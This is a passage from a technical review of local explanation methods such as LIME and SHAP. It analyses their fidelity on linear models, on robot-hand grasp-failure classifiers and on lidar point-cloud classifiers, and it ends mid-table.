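where αⱼ is the weighted share of samples in the bin. If the bin runs from l to u, then

θⱼ = (s/√(2π)) · [exp(−(u − m)²/2s²) − exp(−(l − m)²/2s²)]

where m = (ν²μⱼ + σ²ξⱼ)/(ν² + σ²) and s² = ν²σ²/(ν² + σ²) are the mean and variance of feature j after weighting. This is the same as

βⱼ = aⱼ × (weighted mean of feature j inside the bin − weighted mean outside it)

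A feature that the model does not use has aⱼ = 0, so its coefficient is zero apart from sampling noise. Garreau and von Luxburg confirmed this with f(x) = 10x₁ − 10x₂ and eight unused features. At ν = 1, the coefficients were about 11.4 for x₁, −4.1 for x₂ and zero for the rest. LIME therefore made x₁ look nearly three times as important as x₂, although f is equally steep in both. The size of a coefficient is a poor guide to importance because the bracket in the formula depends on the bin and on where the input lies within it.

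The bracket can also be zero. This happens when the weighted mean m sits exactly at the centre c of the bin, which requires

ν² = σ²(ξⱼ − c)/(c − μⱼ)

Such a width exists whenever the bin's centre lies between the feature's mean and the explained value. When Garreau and von Luxburg reduced ν from 1 to 0.53, the second feature disappeared from the explanation while the first remained.

For a feature with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and an explained value of 0.6, the bin runs from 0 to 0.67, with its centre at 0.34. If the model's slope is aⱼ, the coefficient is 0.29aⱼ at ν = 2, zero at ν = 0.88 regardless of the slope, and −0.25aⱼ at ν = 0.5. The sign reverses because, with such narrow weights, the samples outside the bin that still count lie mostly just above its upper edge, so the mean inside the bin is lower than the mean outside. Narrowing the neighbourhood helped Zhang and colleagues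 to recover the right features, but here it first reduces the coefficient to zero and then reverses its sign.

The surrogate is also inaccurate at the explained input, even though the model is linear. At ν = 2, it treats 0.6 as 0.33, the weighted mean of the bin, which produces an error of 0.27aⱼ.

By default, LIME's software uses slightly different weights, which depend only on how many bins a sample shares with the explained input. All samples in a bin then count equally along that feature, so the kernel width does not affect the coefficients for a linear model. For other models, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* shows that coefficients can still become zero at certain widths. It also finds misleading artefacts when LIME explains models that divide the inputs into boxes, which is a concern for any decision tree, including one trained on a robot hand's grasps. The bins also reduce input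 stability, because the explanation is the same throughout a bin but may change completely at its edge.

### A worked example: a gripper that closes when centred

Let a gripper close if its lateral offset x from the object is less than 1 cm in either direction:

f(x) = 1 if |x| < 1, and 0 otherwise

The offset is the only input. Suppose the gripper is centred, at x = 0, and the surrogate is a straight line without bins, fitted to equally weighted samples from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 cm. An offset to the left has the same effect as an equal offset to the right, so the fitted line has a slope of zero. Its value is 0.68 everywhere, the share of samples for which the gripper closes, and its R² is zero.

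If any output above 0.5 counts as "close", this surrogate gives the right label at x = 0 and agrees with the controller on 68% of the samples. It passes a label-based test of point fidelity, yet it assigns zero attribution to the only input the controller uses. Narrowing the sampling to a standard deviation of 0.3 cm raises the agreement to 99.9%, but the slope is still zero.

LIME's bins avoid the problem in this case. If the training offsets follow the same normal distribution, x = 0 falls on the edge between two bins, and LIME assigns it to the bin from −0.67 to 0. The gripper closes for every sample in that bin but only 58% of the samples outside it, so the coefficient is 0.42.

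| Surrogate at x = 0 | Attribution to the offset | Labels that agree | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, deviation 1 cm | 0 | 68% | 0 |
| Straight line, deviation 0.3 cm | 0 | 99.9% | 0 |
| Quartile bins, deviation 1 cm | 0.42 | 68% | 0.15 |

The binned surrogate identifies the right input, although its R² is only 0.15 and its labels match the controller's no more often than the flat line's do. An R² of zero is a useful warning here, but in a controller with several inputs, the other inputs could raise R² even if the offset still received no attribution.

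SHAP's attribution to the offset again depends on the background data. It is 0.32 if the background follows the same normal distribution, but 0 if the background is a single offset of 0.5 cm. Explaining a second position also shows that the flat line is wrong. At x = 0.9, a straight line fitted to samples with a deviation of 1 cm has a slope of −0.33 per centimetre and an R² of 0.44.

### Models trained to rely on an irrelevant signal

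Researchers can train an image network to depend on a feature they choose in advance, even though they can't write the network as a short formula. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, did this with hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class, so that the network could learn this signal instead of the subject of the image.

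They then measured whether the trained network relied on the signal instead of assuming it did, a check Zhang and colleagues had not made. Their spurious score is the probability that adding the signal to an image of another class switches the prediction to the chosen class. They called a network spurious if it scored above 0.85 and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and class.

The tests covered four gradient-based attribution methods (Input-Gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop); TCAV, which measures the network's dependence on concepts the user defines; and influence functions, which rank training images by their effect on a prediction. They did not include LIME or SHAP. The attribution methods and TCAV could detect a visible signal, such as the tag or the stripes, when the tester knew what it was. They did worse on the blur. The attribution methods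 also sometimes pointed to a signal that the network did not use.

The harder test was to detect a signal that the user does not know about and that is absent from the images being explained. Adebayo and colleagues compared explanations of ordinary images from spurious and normal networks, and none of the methods conclusively distinguished the two. They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, to rate whether a dog classifier was fit for deployment. Participants who had not been told of possible spurious signals could not detect them with SmoothGrad, TCAV or the ranking of training images. Among those who had been told, only TCAV helped, and only for visible signals.

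These tests did not include LIME or SHAP, but part of the difficulty applies to both. LIME for images only hides patches of the image it explains, so it cannot show the effect of a tag that the image does not contain. SHAP can show this effect only if some of its background images contain the tag. LIME's best-known success of this kind was revealing that a classifier identified wolves by the snow behind them, but that snow was visible in the images LIME explained.

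*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It proposes another way to score how well any type of explanation reveals unknown spurious signals, and argues that some explanations may be effective.

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a developer can build a model that makes LIME and SHAP misreport what its decisions are based on. None of the models in the experiments above was designed to deceive.

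### LIME and SHAP under LEAF's metrics

For most deployed models the decision basis is unknown, and a user has to rely on scores. Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi (2021), in *To trust or not to trust an explanation*, compared LIME and SHAP with a software framework called LEAF (Local Explanation evAluation Framework). The user first chooses K, the number of features that the explanation may keep. LEAF then computes four scores, each with a maximum of 1:

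- Local fidelity is neighbourhood fidelity measured by the F1 score, which combines precision and recall.
- Local concordance is point fidelity scored as 1 − |f(x) − g(x)|, or zero if that is negative, where g uses only the K chosen features.
- Reiteration similarity is the average Jaccard index between the feature lists of repeated runs.
- Prescriptivity tests the explanation as advice. LEAF finds the nearest point x′ at which the surrogate's output is ½ and computes 1 − 2|f(x′) − ½|.

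The main example is a random forest that predicts from ten personality traits whether someone often consumes caffeine. For one person, the forest's output was 0.72. With K = 4 and 50 runs, LIME had a local fidelity of 0.762 and SHAP 0.375, while local concordance was 0.78 for LIME and 0.949 for SHAP. SHAP also had higher prescriptivity. SHAP returned the same features in every run, but LIME did not, and the two methods ranked different features as most important.

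These scores do not show that either method is better. Local fidelity favours LIME, as Amparore and colleagues acknowledge, because LEAF measures it on the kind of samples to which LIME fits its surrogate. SHAP's attributions describe the effect of keeping or replacing features, so LEAF has to convert them into the slopes of a linear model before scoring them. SHAP's concordance would be exactly 1 with all ten features, and it is lower only because the four largest attributions bring the total to 0.67 instead of 0.72. Since the true reasons for the forest's output are unknown, the scores do not show which list of features is right.

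SHAP's perfect stability also depended on the small number of features. By default, its software evaluates up to 2F + 2¹¹ sets of features, where F is the number of features. This covers every possible set when there are at most 11 features; with more, the software samples the sets. On three other datasets, with 15, 30 and 279 features, SHAP's explanations also varied between runs, and Amparore and colleagues conclude that SHAP is not generally more stable than LIME. On the caffeine data, both methods had very poor local fidelity when the black box was a small neural network or a support vector machine.

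Prescriptivity is the most informative of LEAF's scores for detecting when an explanation misses the basis of a decision, because it tests the changes derived from the surrogate on the model itself. In one example, a network gave a 49-year-old smoker a heart-risk score of 0.81. Changing three features according to SHAP's explanation, including a cut in systolic blood pressure from 235 to 125.5, lowered the score to about 0.49, close to the target of 0.5. The flat surrogate for the gripper would fail this test because its output is 0.68 everywhere, so no point x′ exists. A good score does not prove that all the changed features were needed.

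### More flexible surrogates

Several newer methods are designed to raise fidelity by changing the region or the shape of the surrogate. MASALA (Anwar, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024) keeps the linear surrogate and chooses its region automatically. For each feature, it divides the training data into intervals in which the model's predictions follow a roughly straight line. It then fits a linear regression to the training points that share every interval with the explained input. The explanation is as easy to read as LIME's and is identical in every run.

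Anwar and colleagues measured fidelity as the error at the explained input, averaged over 20 inputs. For a model that predicts the remaining life of aircraft engines, MASALA's error was 35.9, compared with 67 to 71 for LIME and 61 to 67 for CHILLI, a variant of LIME that follows the training data more closely. For a network that predicts air temperature, MASALA's error was 0.50, but LIME's was 0.01 or less at its two narrowest kernel widths. LIME's explanations at those widths were much less consistent, scoring 0.54 and 0.56 compared with 1.00 for MASALA.

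Low point error is weak evidence of a good explanation. In the gripper example, if MASALA's clustering separated the interval between −1 and 1 cm, its surrogate would be constant at 1 there. The error at x = 0 would be zero and the consistency perfect, but the slope, and therefore the attribution, would again be zero. The interval itself would reveal the controller's rule, so users would benefit from reading the intervals along with the coefficients.

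NDT-LIME, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos's method, changes the type of surrogate. It fits a decision tree to the samples, converts the tree into a small neural network with gradual splits, and trains that network further to match the black box. In their tests, the black box was a network with four hidden layers. The table gives R² for three surrogates and run-to-run stability for two of them.

| Dataset | R², linear | R², tree | R², NDT-LIME | Stability, linear | Stability, NDT-LIME |
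|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 | 0.999 | 0.973 |
| Breast Cancer | 0.527 | 0.686 | 0.785 | 0.997 | 0.991 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 | 0.980 | 0.816 |
| Ames Housing | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 | 0.998 | 0.990 |

The gains are large on some datasets, but an ordinary tree provides about nine tenths of the improvement on California Housing, and NDT-LIME fits worse than a linear model on Ames Housing. GLIME, which keeps a linear surrogate but changes the sampling, scored higher than NDT-LIME on both Ames Housing (0.913) and Breast Cancer (0.825).

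Better sampling also accounts for much of the gain in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, whose method fits straight segments joined at knots. The method's average error was 64.8% below LIME's, but LEMON, which keeps a linear surrogate and samples directly from a ball around the input, already reduced the error by 47%. Users can therefore get much of the improvement and still have a short list of coefficients.

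The more flexible surrogates are harder to interpret. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos maintain that a user can still trace an input's path through the tree. But their gradual splits replace a yes-or-no answer of ±1 with tanh(u), where u is the distance from the threshold. If features run from 0 to 1, u is at most 1 and tanh(u) is at most 0.76, so every input goes partly down both branches unless further training sharpens the splits. In a segmented surrogate, a model with output x can appear as two segments with coefficients 1 and −1, one for each side of a knot at zero. Adding the coefficients would then give the feature an attribution of zero.

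Higher fidelity would not necessarily correct the gripper's explanation either. In their theoretical analysis, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos define the explanation as the surrogate's gradient, which is its slope in each feature. A smooth surrogate that reproduced the gripper's behaviour almost perfectly would be symmetric about x = 0, so its gradient there, and therefore the explanation, would be zero. A decision tree with two splits would instead give the rule that the gripper closes when the offset is between −1 and 1 cm.

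## Classifiers that predict when a robot hand will drop an object

A decision tree is a readable series of threshold tests, so an engineer can check an explanation of its output against the rule that produced it. This check was possible in a 2025 study by University of Louisville researchers of classifiers that predict whether a robot hand will drop a ball. In a second study that year, they used the same simulated data to train a classifier together with its own explainer and compared the result with LIME.

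### The simulated Shadow hand

Ugo Cupcic, chief technical architect at the Shadow Robot Company, generated the data in a simulator called the Smart Grasping Sandbox. The simulated robot is a three-fingered Shadow hand on a UR10 industrial arm. The hand grasps a ball, the arm shakes it, and the simulator measures the distance between the ball and the palm. This distance stays constant in a stable grasp, so each grasp's robustness score is based on how much the distance varies. Cupcic started from a grasp that worked and varied the hand's pose at random, which produced roughly equal numbers of stable and unstable grasps.

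Each finger has three joints, and the simulator records the position, velocity and effort (torque) of each, for 27 readings in total. Alvanpour, Acun and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Post Hoc Explainable Methods for Robotic Grasp Failure Prediction*, left out the positions and used the other 18 readings as inputs. They followed Cupcic, who argued that the shape of the hand depends on the object and that a predictor should work for any object. This dataset can't be used to test whether their predictor does, because the hand grasps only a ball, according to OpenML's *Grasping-Dataset* (2022).

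The dataset has 992,641 rows, 55% of them labelled as failures. Alvanpour and colleagues describe the rows as nearly a million grasp attempts, but OpenML lists only 53,937 experiments, with measurements numbered from 0 to 29. The rows are therefore snapshots, about 18 per grasp. Alvanpour and colleagues do not report keeping the snapshots of each grasp together when they split the data, so the test set may contain snapshots of grasps that were also in the training set. The single tree can hardly have memorised those grasps, though, because it has at most 256 leaves for some 800,000 training rows, or about 3,000 rows per leaf on average.

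That tree applies up to eight tests in a row. Its AUC was 0.852, which is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen failure a higher risk than a randomly chosen stable grasp. A random forest of 300 trees with the same depth limit reached 0.871. The forest caught 67% of the failures, and 95% of its warnings were correct.

### TreeInterpreter and Tree-SHAP

Alvanpour and colleagues explained both models with LIME and with two methods that work only on trees. One of these, TreeInterpreter, follows the input down the tree. Each node has an average output, here the share of failures among the training samples that reached it. When the input moves from one node to the next, this average changes, and the method credits the change to the feature that decided the move. These contributions and the average at the root add up to the tree's output. For a forest, TreeInterpreter averages the contributions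 over all the trees.

Tree-SHAP computes Shapley values from the same tree. Its usual version finds v(S), the expected output when only the features in S are known, by following the input's own branch at tests on features in S and both branches at all other tests. It weights those two branches by their shares of the training samples. Neither method draws random samples or fits a surrogate, so each gives the same attributions every time it runs on the same input.

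A small example shows how they differ. Suppose that a tree predicts a drop only if fingers 3 and 1 both press weakly, and that each finger does so in half of the training samples, independently of the other. The tree tests finger 3 first and, if it is weak, finger 1. For a grasp with two weak fingers, the average rises from 0.25 at the root to 0.5 after the first test and 1 after the second. TreeInterpreter therefore gives finger 3 an attribution of 0.25 and finger 1 an attribution of 0.5. Tree-SHAP averages over both orders of arrival and gives each finger

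½ × [(0.5 − 0.25) + (1 − 0.5)] = 0.375

A tree that tested finger 1 first would make the same predictions and have the same Tree-SHAP attributions, but its two TreeInterpreter attributions would swap.

### Two measures of rank agreement

For each test case, Alvanpour and colleagues compared the three highest-ranked features from each pair of methods. Kendall's tau counts the pairs of features that two lists put in the same order (C) and in opposite orders (D):

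τ = (C − D) / [n(n − 1)/2]

Kendall's tau runs from −1 for reversed lists to 1 for identical ones. Three features form only three pairs, so without ties tau can only be 1, 0.33, −0.33 or −1. A tau of 0.3 means one pair is reversed. Tau also requires both lists to contain the same features, and two top-three lists often don't.

Rank-biased overlap (RBO) works for lists with different features. If A_d is the share of features that the two lists have in common in their first d places, then

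RBO = (1 − p) Σ p^(d−1) A_d

where p, set here to 0.8, determines how fast the weight falls for lower places. RBO runs from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists. If the sum stops after three places, however, identical lists score only 1 − 0.8³ = 0.49. Alvanpour and colleagues report values up to 0.9, so they must have rescaled or extended the sum, but they do not describe how. If their figure is a plain average of A₁, A₂ and A₃, then 0.9 means that two lists share their first two places but not the third, and 0.3 means that they have one feature in common.

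### How far the three methods agreed

The table gives the median agreement for each type of prediction. A missed failure is a failed grasp that the model predicted to be stable, and a false alarm is the reverse.

| Prediction | Methods compared | Tree, tau | Tree, RBO | Forest, tau | Forest, RBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, failure | Tree-SHAP and TreeInterpreter | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| | Tree-SHAP and LIME | 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
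| | LIME and TreeInterpreter | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Correct, stable | Tree-SHAP and TreeInterpreter | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| | Tree-SHAP and LIME | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| | LIME and TreeInterpreter | 0.3 | 0.0 | −0.3 | 0.4 |
| Missed failure | Tree-SHAP and TreeInterpreter | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| | Tree-SHAP and LIME | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| | LIME and TreeInterpreter | 0.3 | 0.0 | −0.3 | 0.4 |
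| False alarm | Tree-SHAP and TreeInterpreter | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.9 |
| | Tree-SHAP and LIME | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| | LIME and TreeInterpreter | −0.3 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.3 |

The tau columns are hard to believe. When the tree predicted a stable grasp, LIME and TreeInterpreter had a median RBO of 0.0, so their lists typically had no feature in common. Tau would then have no pair of shared features whose order it could compare, yet it is listed as 0.3. For correctly predicted failures, Alvanpour and colleagues read the tree's tau of 1 as perfect agreement among all three methods, but identical lists would also have an RBO of 1, and LIME's RBO is 0.3 or 0.4. One possible cause is that the software correlated the features' names or column numbers instead of their ranks.

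RBO is the better measure, and it contradicts Alvanpour and colleagues' conclusion that the methods agreed more on the simpler model, the tree. By RBO, the methods agreed more on the forest in eight of the twelve comparisons and equally on both models in three. The conclusion therefore rests on the doubtful values of tau. The study's other main finding still holds. Tree-SHAP and TreeInterpreter agreed with each other (0.6 to 0.9) much more than either agreed with LIME (0.0 to 0.6).

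The rows for missed failures and correctly predicted stable grasps are almost identical. In both cases the model predicted "stable", and none of the three methods receives the true outcome, so an explanation cannot show that the model missed a failure.

It is less clear why LIME and TreeInterpreter shared no features on the tree's "stable" predictions. If one method ranked features by their contribution towards failure and the other by their contribution towards stability, the lists would differ completely even if the methods agreed. Alvanpour and colleagues do not say how they treated the sign of the contributions. They also do not report repeated LIME runs, although LIME's random sampling alone can change its top features. A second LIME run on each case would have shown how much of the disagreement came from sampling.

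### What the readable tree can settle

For a grasp that the tree correctly predicted would fail, Tree-SHAP and TreeInterpreter both ranked the effort in joint 1 of finger 3 first, while LIME ranked the effort in joint 1 of finger 1 first. The tree's path for this grasp would show whether the tree tested the effort in that joint of finger 1. If it did not, changing that effort alone could not have changed the prediction, and LIME's ranking would reflect how the tree classifies other grasps. If it did, the threshold would show how much the effort had to change to send the grasp down another branch.

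Alvanpour and colleagues do not report the path, so the disagreement is unresolved. With a few lines of code, they could have tested fidelity instead of only comparing methods, by checking LIME's first feature against the path in all 99,264 test cases. This test would have been fairer for LIME than for TreeInterpreter, which computes its attributions from the path and so cannot attribute a prediction to a feature that is not on it.

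The path through the tree doesn't show which of the tested features mattered most. In the example with two weak fingers, the tree predicts a drop only when both conditions hold, so the rule gives no reason to rank one above the other. TreeInterpreter ranks finger 1 first only because the tree tests it last. Any ranking depends on a further choice of method, such as averaging each feature's effect over the orders in which features can be added, or measuring the effect of a small change in each feature. Reading the rule is impractical for the forest, where one prediction can involve up to 2,400 tests.

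### Run times

Alvanpour and colleagues timed the methods on a virtual machine with a 2.2 GHz processor.

| Model | TreeInterpreter | Tree-SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.00001 s | 0.00024 s | 3.33 s |
| Random forest | 0.00234 s | 0.07646 s | 4.67 s |

On the forest, TreeInterpreter was 33 times as fast as Tree-SHAP and about 2,000 times as fast as LIME. The abstract's figure of 24 times matches the result for the single tree. At these speeds, LIME would take about nine days to explain every test case for both models, and TreeInterpreter would take four minutes.

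Replacing one tree with a forest of 300 added only 1.3 seconds to LIME's running time, so about 70% of its time on the forest went on work other than querying the model, and a faster classifier would not reduce that. Cupcic wanted the classifier to detect a bad grasp early enough for the robot to grasp again. A LIME explanation, which takes almost five seconds, is of little use for that, but Tree-SHAP's 76 milliseconds might be acceptable.

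### Training a classifier together with its explainer

Acun, Ashary and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Local Explainability in Robotic Grasp Failure Prediction*, changed the classifier to make it easier to explain. They extended the approach of Acun and Nasraoui's *In-Training Explainability Frameworks* (2023) from explanations of a whole model to explanations of single predictions. Their classifier is a factorization machine, which computes the score

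w₀ + Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩ xᵢxⱼ

The last sum runs over all pairs of inputs. Each input i has a short vector vᵢ, and the dot product ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩ sets how strongly inputs i and j interact. The explainer is a sparse logistic regression, which has no pairwise terms.

Training has two parts. The logistic regression learns to predict the true labels. The factorization machine also learns from the labels, but with a penalty for disagreeing with the logistic regression:

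loss = prediction error + λ × JS

Here JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two models' predicted probabilities, averaged over the ten nearest training examples. For distributions P and Q with average M, it is

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. JS is 0 when the models agree. It is about 0.21 when one gives a stable grasp a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.3, and it cannot exceed 0.69. The logistic regression learns from the labels alone, so the penalty moves only the classifier. In effect, it discourages the classifier from using the pairwise terms that the explainer cannot express.

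To explain a new grasp, the method finds the grasp's k nearest neighbours in the data, continues training a copy of the logistic regression on them, and uses the adjusted coefficients as the explanation.

The penalty reduces accuracy. In the table, fidelity is also an AUC. It measures how well the explainer's scores separate grasps the classifier labels stable from those it labels unstable.

| Model | AUC | Fidelity of the explainer | Lead over logistic regression |
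|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.808 | – | – |
| Factorization machine, no penalty | 0.834 | 0.753 | 0.026 |
| λ = 0.01 | 0.833 | 0.786 | 0.025 |
| λ = 0.05 | 0.824 | 0.872 | 0.016 |
| λ = 0.1 | 0.812 | 0.956 | 0.004 |

At λ = 0.1, AUC falls from 0.833 to 0.812, which Acun and colleagues call a modest decrease of 2.5%. That drop removes about 85% of the black box's lead over the logistic regression, which is the reason to use a black box at all. An engineer could instead deploy the logistic regression, whose coefficients describe it exactly, and lose only another 0.004 of AUC. A λ of 0.05 is easier to defend because it keeps about 60% of the lead and still raises fidelity considerably.

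### Testing the comparison with LIME

Acun and colleagues compared their method with LIME at λ = 0.25 and k = 100, averaging over five runs. Point fidelity is how often the explainer and the classifier give the explained grasp the same label, and neighbourhood fidelity is how often they agree on its neighbours. Stability is based on the distance between explanations of slightly altered versions of one grasp, so a lower score is better.

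| Method | Point fidelity | Neighbourhood fidelity | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.700 | 0.741 | 0.215 |
| Classifier trained with its explainer | 0.917 | 0.960 | 0.022 |

LIME's point fidelity is poor. In the study by Alvanpour and colleagues, the forest predicted a stable grasp in 61% of cases, so a surrogate that always predicted "stable" would have scored 0.61. The new method's advantage is harder to interpret, because Acun and colleagues do not specify which classifier LIME explained. If LIME explained the factorization machine without the penalty, the two methods explained different models, and the new method's model was easier to explain. LIME's score of only 0.70 would be surprising if it had explained the penalised classifier, because training had pushed that classifier towards a linear model. A proper comparison would apply both explainers to both classifiers.

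The AUC table has no entry for λ = 0.25 either. Acun and colleagues say the AUC falls to about 0.81 as λ rises to 1, so the classifier in the comparison had probably lost most of its advantage over the logistic regression.

They also give no settings for LIME, including how it altered the inputs, how many samples it used, its kernel width and how many features it kept. All of these affect LIME's fidelity, so 0.700 comes from one unknown configuration and may not be the best LIME can do on these data.

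The measure of neighbourhood fidelity also favoured the new method. Acun and colleagues define it as agreement on recorded grasps near the explained one. LIME fits its surrogate to artificial inputs, whereas the new explainer had trained on those same recorded grasps, so its score of 0.960 partly measures how well it fits its own training data. Scoring both methods on nearby grasps that neither had used would remove this advantage.

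The stability scores are distances between lists of coefficients, so they depend on the coefficients' units. LIME's coefficients normally describe changes in probability, whereas those of a logistic regression describe changes in log odds. Doubling all the coefficients doubles the score without changing the ranking of the features. Acun and colleagues do not mention putting both sets of coefficients on a common scale, and unless they did, the scores of 0.215 and 0.022 are not comparable.

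The new method's own stability score also varied with the number of neighbours.

| Neighbours | Neighbourhood fidelity | Stability | Time per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.883 | 0.2152 | 0.012 s |
| 10 | 0.935 | 0.0505 | 0.013 s |
| 100 | 0.967 | 0.0015 | 0.014 s |

The score for three neighbours, 0.2152, matches LIME's to four decimal places, and Acun and colleagues do not comment on this. The match could be a coincidence, but a copying error in one of the tables is more likely, even though the spreads differ (0.0175 here and 0.1667 for LIME). If so, either LIME's stability or the new method's stability at three neighbours is unknown, depending on which method the number belongs to. The score for 100 neighbours is 0.0015 in this table but 0.0219 in the comparison with LIME, although λ and k are the same.

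The score improves with more neighbours partly because of how the method works. A slight change to a grasp may replace one of its three nearest neighbours, which is a third of the data used to adjust the explainer, but replacing one of 100 makes little difference. Without any adjustment, the score would be a perfect 0. Acun and colleagues do not report the fidelity of the unadjusted logistic regression in this comparison, so it is unclear how much the local adjustment improves fidelity.

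They conclude that their method is faster than LIME but give no run time for LIME. Their method takes 14 milliseconds, while Alvanpour and colleagues measured three to five seconds for LIME, although with different models and computers. Unlike LIME, which only needs to query the classifier, their method requires an engineer to retrain it, which is impossible if a supplier delivers it as a finished product.

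### Why agreement between methods is not fidelity

Tree-SHAP and TreeInterpreter agree well partly because they use the same information. Suppose that in the example with two weak fingers, finger 3 now presses weakly in 90% of the training samples and finger 1 in 10%. For a grasp with both fingers weak, TreeInterpreter attributes 0.01 to finger 3 and 0.90 to finger 1, while Tree-SHAP attributes 0.055 and 0.855. Both methods rank the fingers in the same order, so tau and RBO are both 1.

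A firmer grip by either finger 1 or finger 3 alone would take the predicted probability of a drop from 1 to 0, so a removal test would rank the two fingers equally. Both methods rank finger 1 higher because its weak grip is rare in the training data. Their rankings therefore reflect what makes this grasp unusual, and an engineer who wants to know what would change the prediction might wrongly conclude that finger 3 hardly matters. Comparing the two methods would not reveal this problem because they agree, and neither Louisville study ran a removal test.

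The two studies also differ on which input matters most. Alvanpour and colleagues found that it was the effort in joint 1 of finger 3, for both their tree and their forest. They consider this consistent with mechanical principles because joint 1 touches the object first. Acun and colleagues found that the effort in joint 2 of finger 3 had the most influence and made failure more likely. Each result may be correct for its own model, since the models and their inputs differ. But the hand and the ball are the same in both studies, so at least one ranking is a poor guide to why the hand drops the ball.

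### What the simulation leaves out

Alvanpour and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator has idealised contacts, simplified friction and noiseless sensors. When an effort reading is close to one of the tree's thresholds, a small measurement error can send the grasp down another branch and change both the output and the attributions. Because both studies used noiseless data, neither could measure how often this would happen on a real hand.

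The simulator also produced readings that no real hand could produce. OpenML lists positions of up to 43 for joint 3 of finger 1. If the unit is radians, as is usual in robot software, that is almost seven full turns. The joint's velocity has a standard deviation of 17 but a minimum of −2,405. Alvanpour and colleagues kept such values as legitimate results of the simulated physics. The extreme values may have affected the second study more, because Acun and colleagues divided each input by its standard deviation before searching for neighbours. A few extreme values inflate the standard deviation, so after the division, ordinary differences in that joint's velocity have little effect on which grasps count as similar.

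Alvanpour and colleagues write that Shadow validated the simulator against its physical robot. In his account of the dataset, Cupcic describes no such test and lists transfer to the real robot as a future challenge.

Physical data of this kind exist on a smaller scale. In *Supermarket-6DoF*, Toskov and Cosgun (2025) recorded 1,500 grasps of 20 supermarket objects by a real robot, noting whether each grasp succeeded and whether it held when they disturbed the object. But their predictions use point clouds, so the dataset cannot directly test classifiers that use joint effort.

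To test directly whether a joint highlighted in an explanation affects the grasp, an engineer could run the shake on a physical Shadow hand, change the effort in that joint, and compare the drop rates. If about half the grasps fail, 200 grasps in each condition would give a standard error of five percentage points for the difference, enough to detect an effect of ten points or more. The engineer can check separately whether the joint affects the classifier's prediction by changing the same input in simulation and querying the model again.

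## Lidar object classifiers and anomaly detectors in autonomous vehicles

A lidar measures distances with laser pulses and returns a point cloud, a set of points with three coordinates each. The points have no fixed order and do not lie on a grid, so LIME cannot use the superpixels it uses as features in camera images. An autonomous vehicle may use a classifier to name the object that a cloud represents, and an anomaly detector to flag other vehicles that broadcast false positions or speeds. The detector's input is a short table of numbers, which LIME and SHAP can handle without adaptation.

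### Applying LIME to a point cloud

In 2021, Tan and Kotthaus adapted LIME to explain PointNet, a neural network that classifies point clouds. Their method has four steps.

1. Choose the cluster centres. Farthest point sampling picks one point at a time, always the one farthest from those already picked, which spreads the centres over the whole object.
2. Group the points. K-means clustering assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats. Each cluster then serves as one feature.
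3. Delete a random selection of clusters, many times over, and record PointNet's score for the class it predicted for the whole object.
4. Fit LIME's weighted linear model to the scores.

They tested the method on 1,000 objects, each with 1,024 points, from ModelNet40, a collection of 12,311 computer-aided design (CAD) models in 40 classes. They recommend using 128 clusters of about eight points each and 1,000 altered clouds, which takes 5.6 seconds per explanation. With fewer, larger clusters, the same cluster can contain points that raise the score and points that lower it, and their effects cancel in its single coefficient. Smaller clusters need more samples and no longer correspond to recognisable parts.

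### Deleting, moving and replacing points

Deleting clusters of points produces shapes that are absent from the training data. If LIME deletes each of an airplane's 32 clusters with probability ½, the typical sample loses half its points, and only about one in 780,000 keeps 29 or more clusters. LIME therefore fits its surrogate almost entirely to fragments, such as a tail and half a wing, although the classifier was trained on whole objects. A part's attribution then mixes its role in the original decision with the classifier's response to unfamiliar shapes.

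Other methods move the points instead. Mulawade, Garth and Wiebel (2025), in *XAI for Point Cloud Data using Perturbations based on Meaningful Segmentation*, shift all the points of a part, such as an airplane's wings, to one location. Tan and Kotthaus object that the resulting cluster may itself affect the output. This matters little for PointNet, which computes features for each point separately and keeps only the maximum of each feature over all points. Copies of a point don't change its output, so moving a cluster onto a point that remains in the cloud is equivalent to deleting the cluster. The objection is stronger for networks that compare each point with its neighbours.

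Mulawade and colleagues use a separate network to divide the object into parts. They take the absolute change in the class score as each part's attribution, without fitting a surrogate, so the attribution does not show whether the part raised or lowered the score. They choose the network according to the predicted class, so a misclassified object is divided into the parts of the wrong class, which is a drawback when engineers want to explain errors.

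In *MiSS*, Xing and Lagniez (2026) replace hidden regions with realistic patches from a stored bank. They look for the smallest set of regions that preserves the prediction with at least a chosen probability, say 95%, when random patches fill the rest. They use a linear surrogate to suggest candidate sets, then test each set on the classifier itself. A poor surrogate can therefore slow the search, but it does not change which sets are sufficient. The result still depends on the patches, which can be realistic individually but combine into an unrealistic object.

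### Fidelity of the linear surrogate

Tan and Kotthaus measured how well the surrogate fitted PointNet's scores with different settings.

| Clusters | Altered clouds | R² | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
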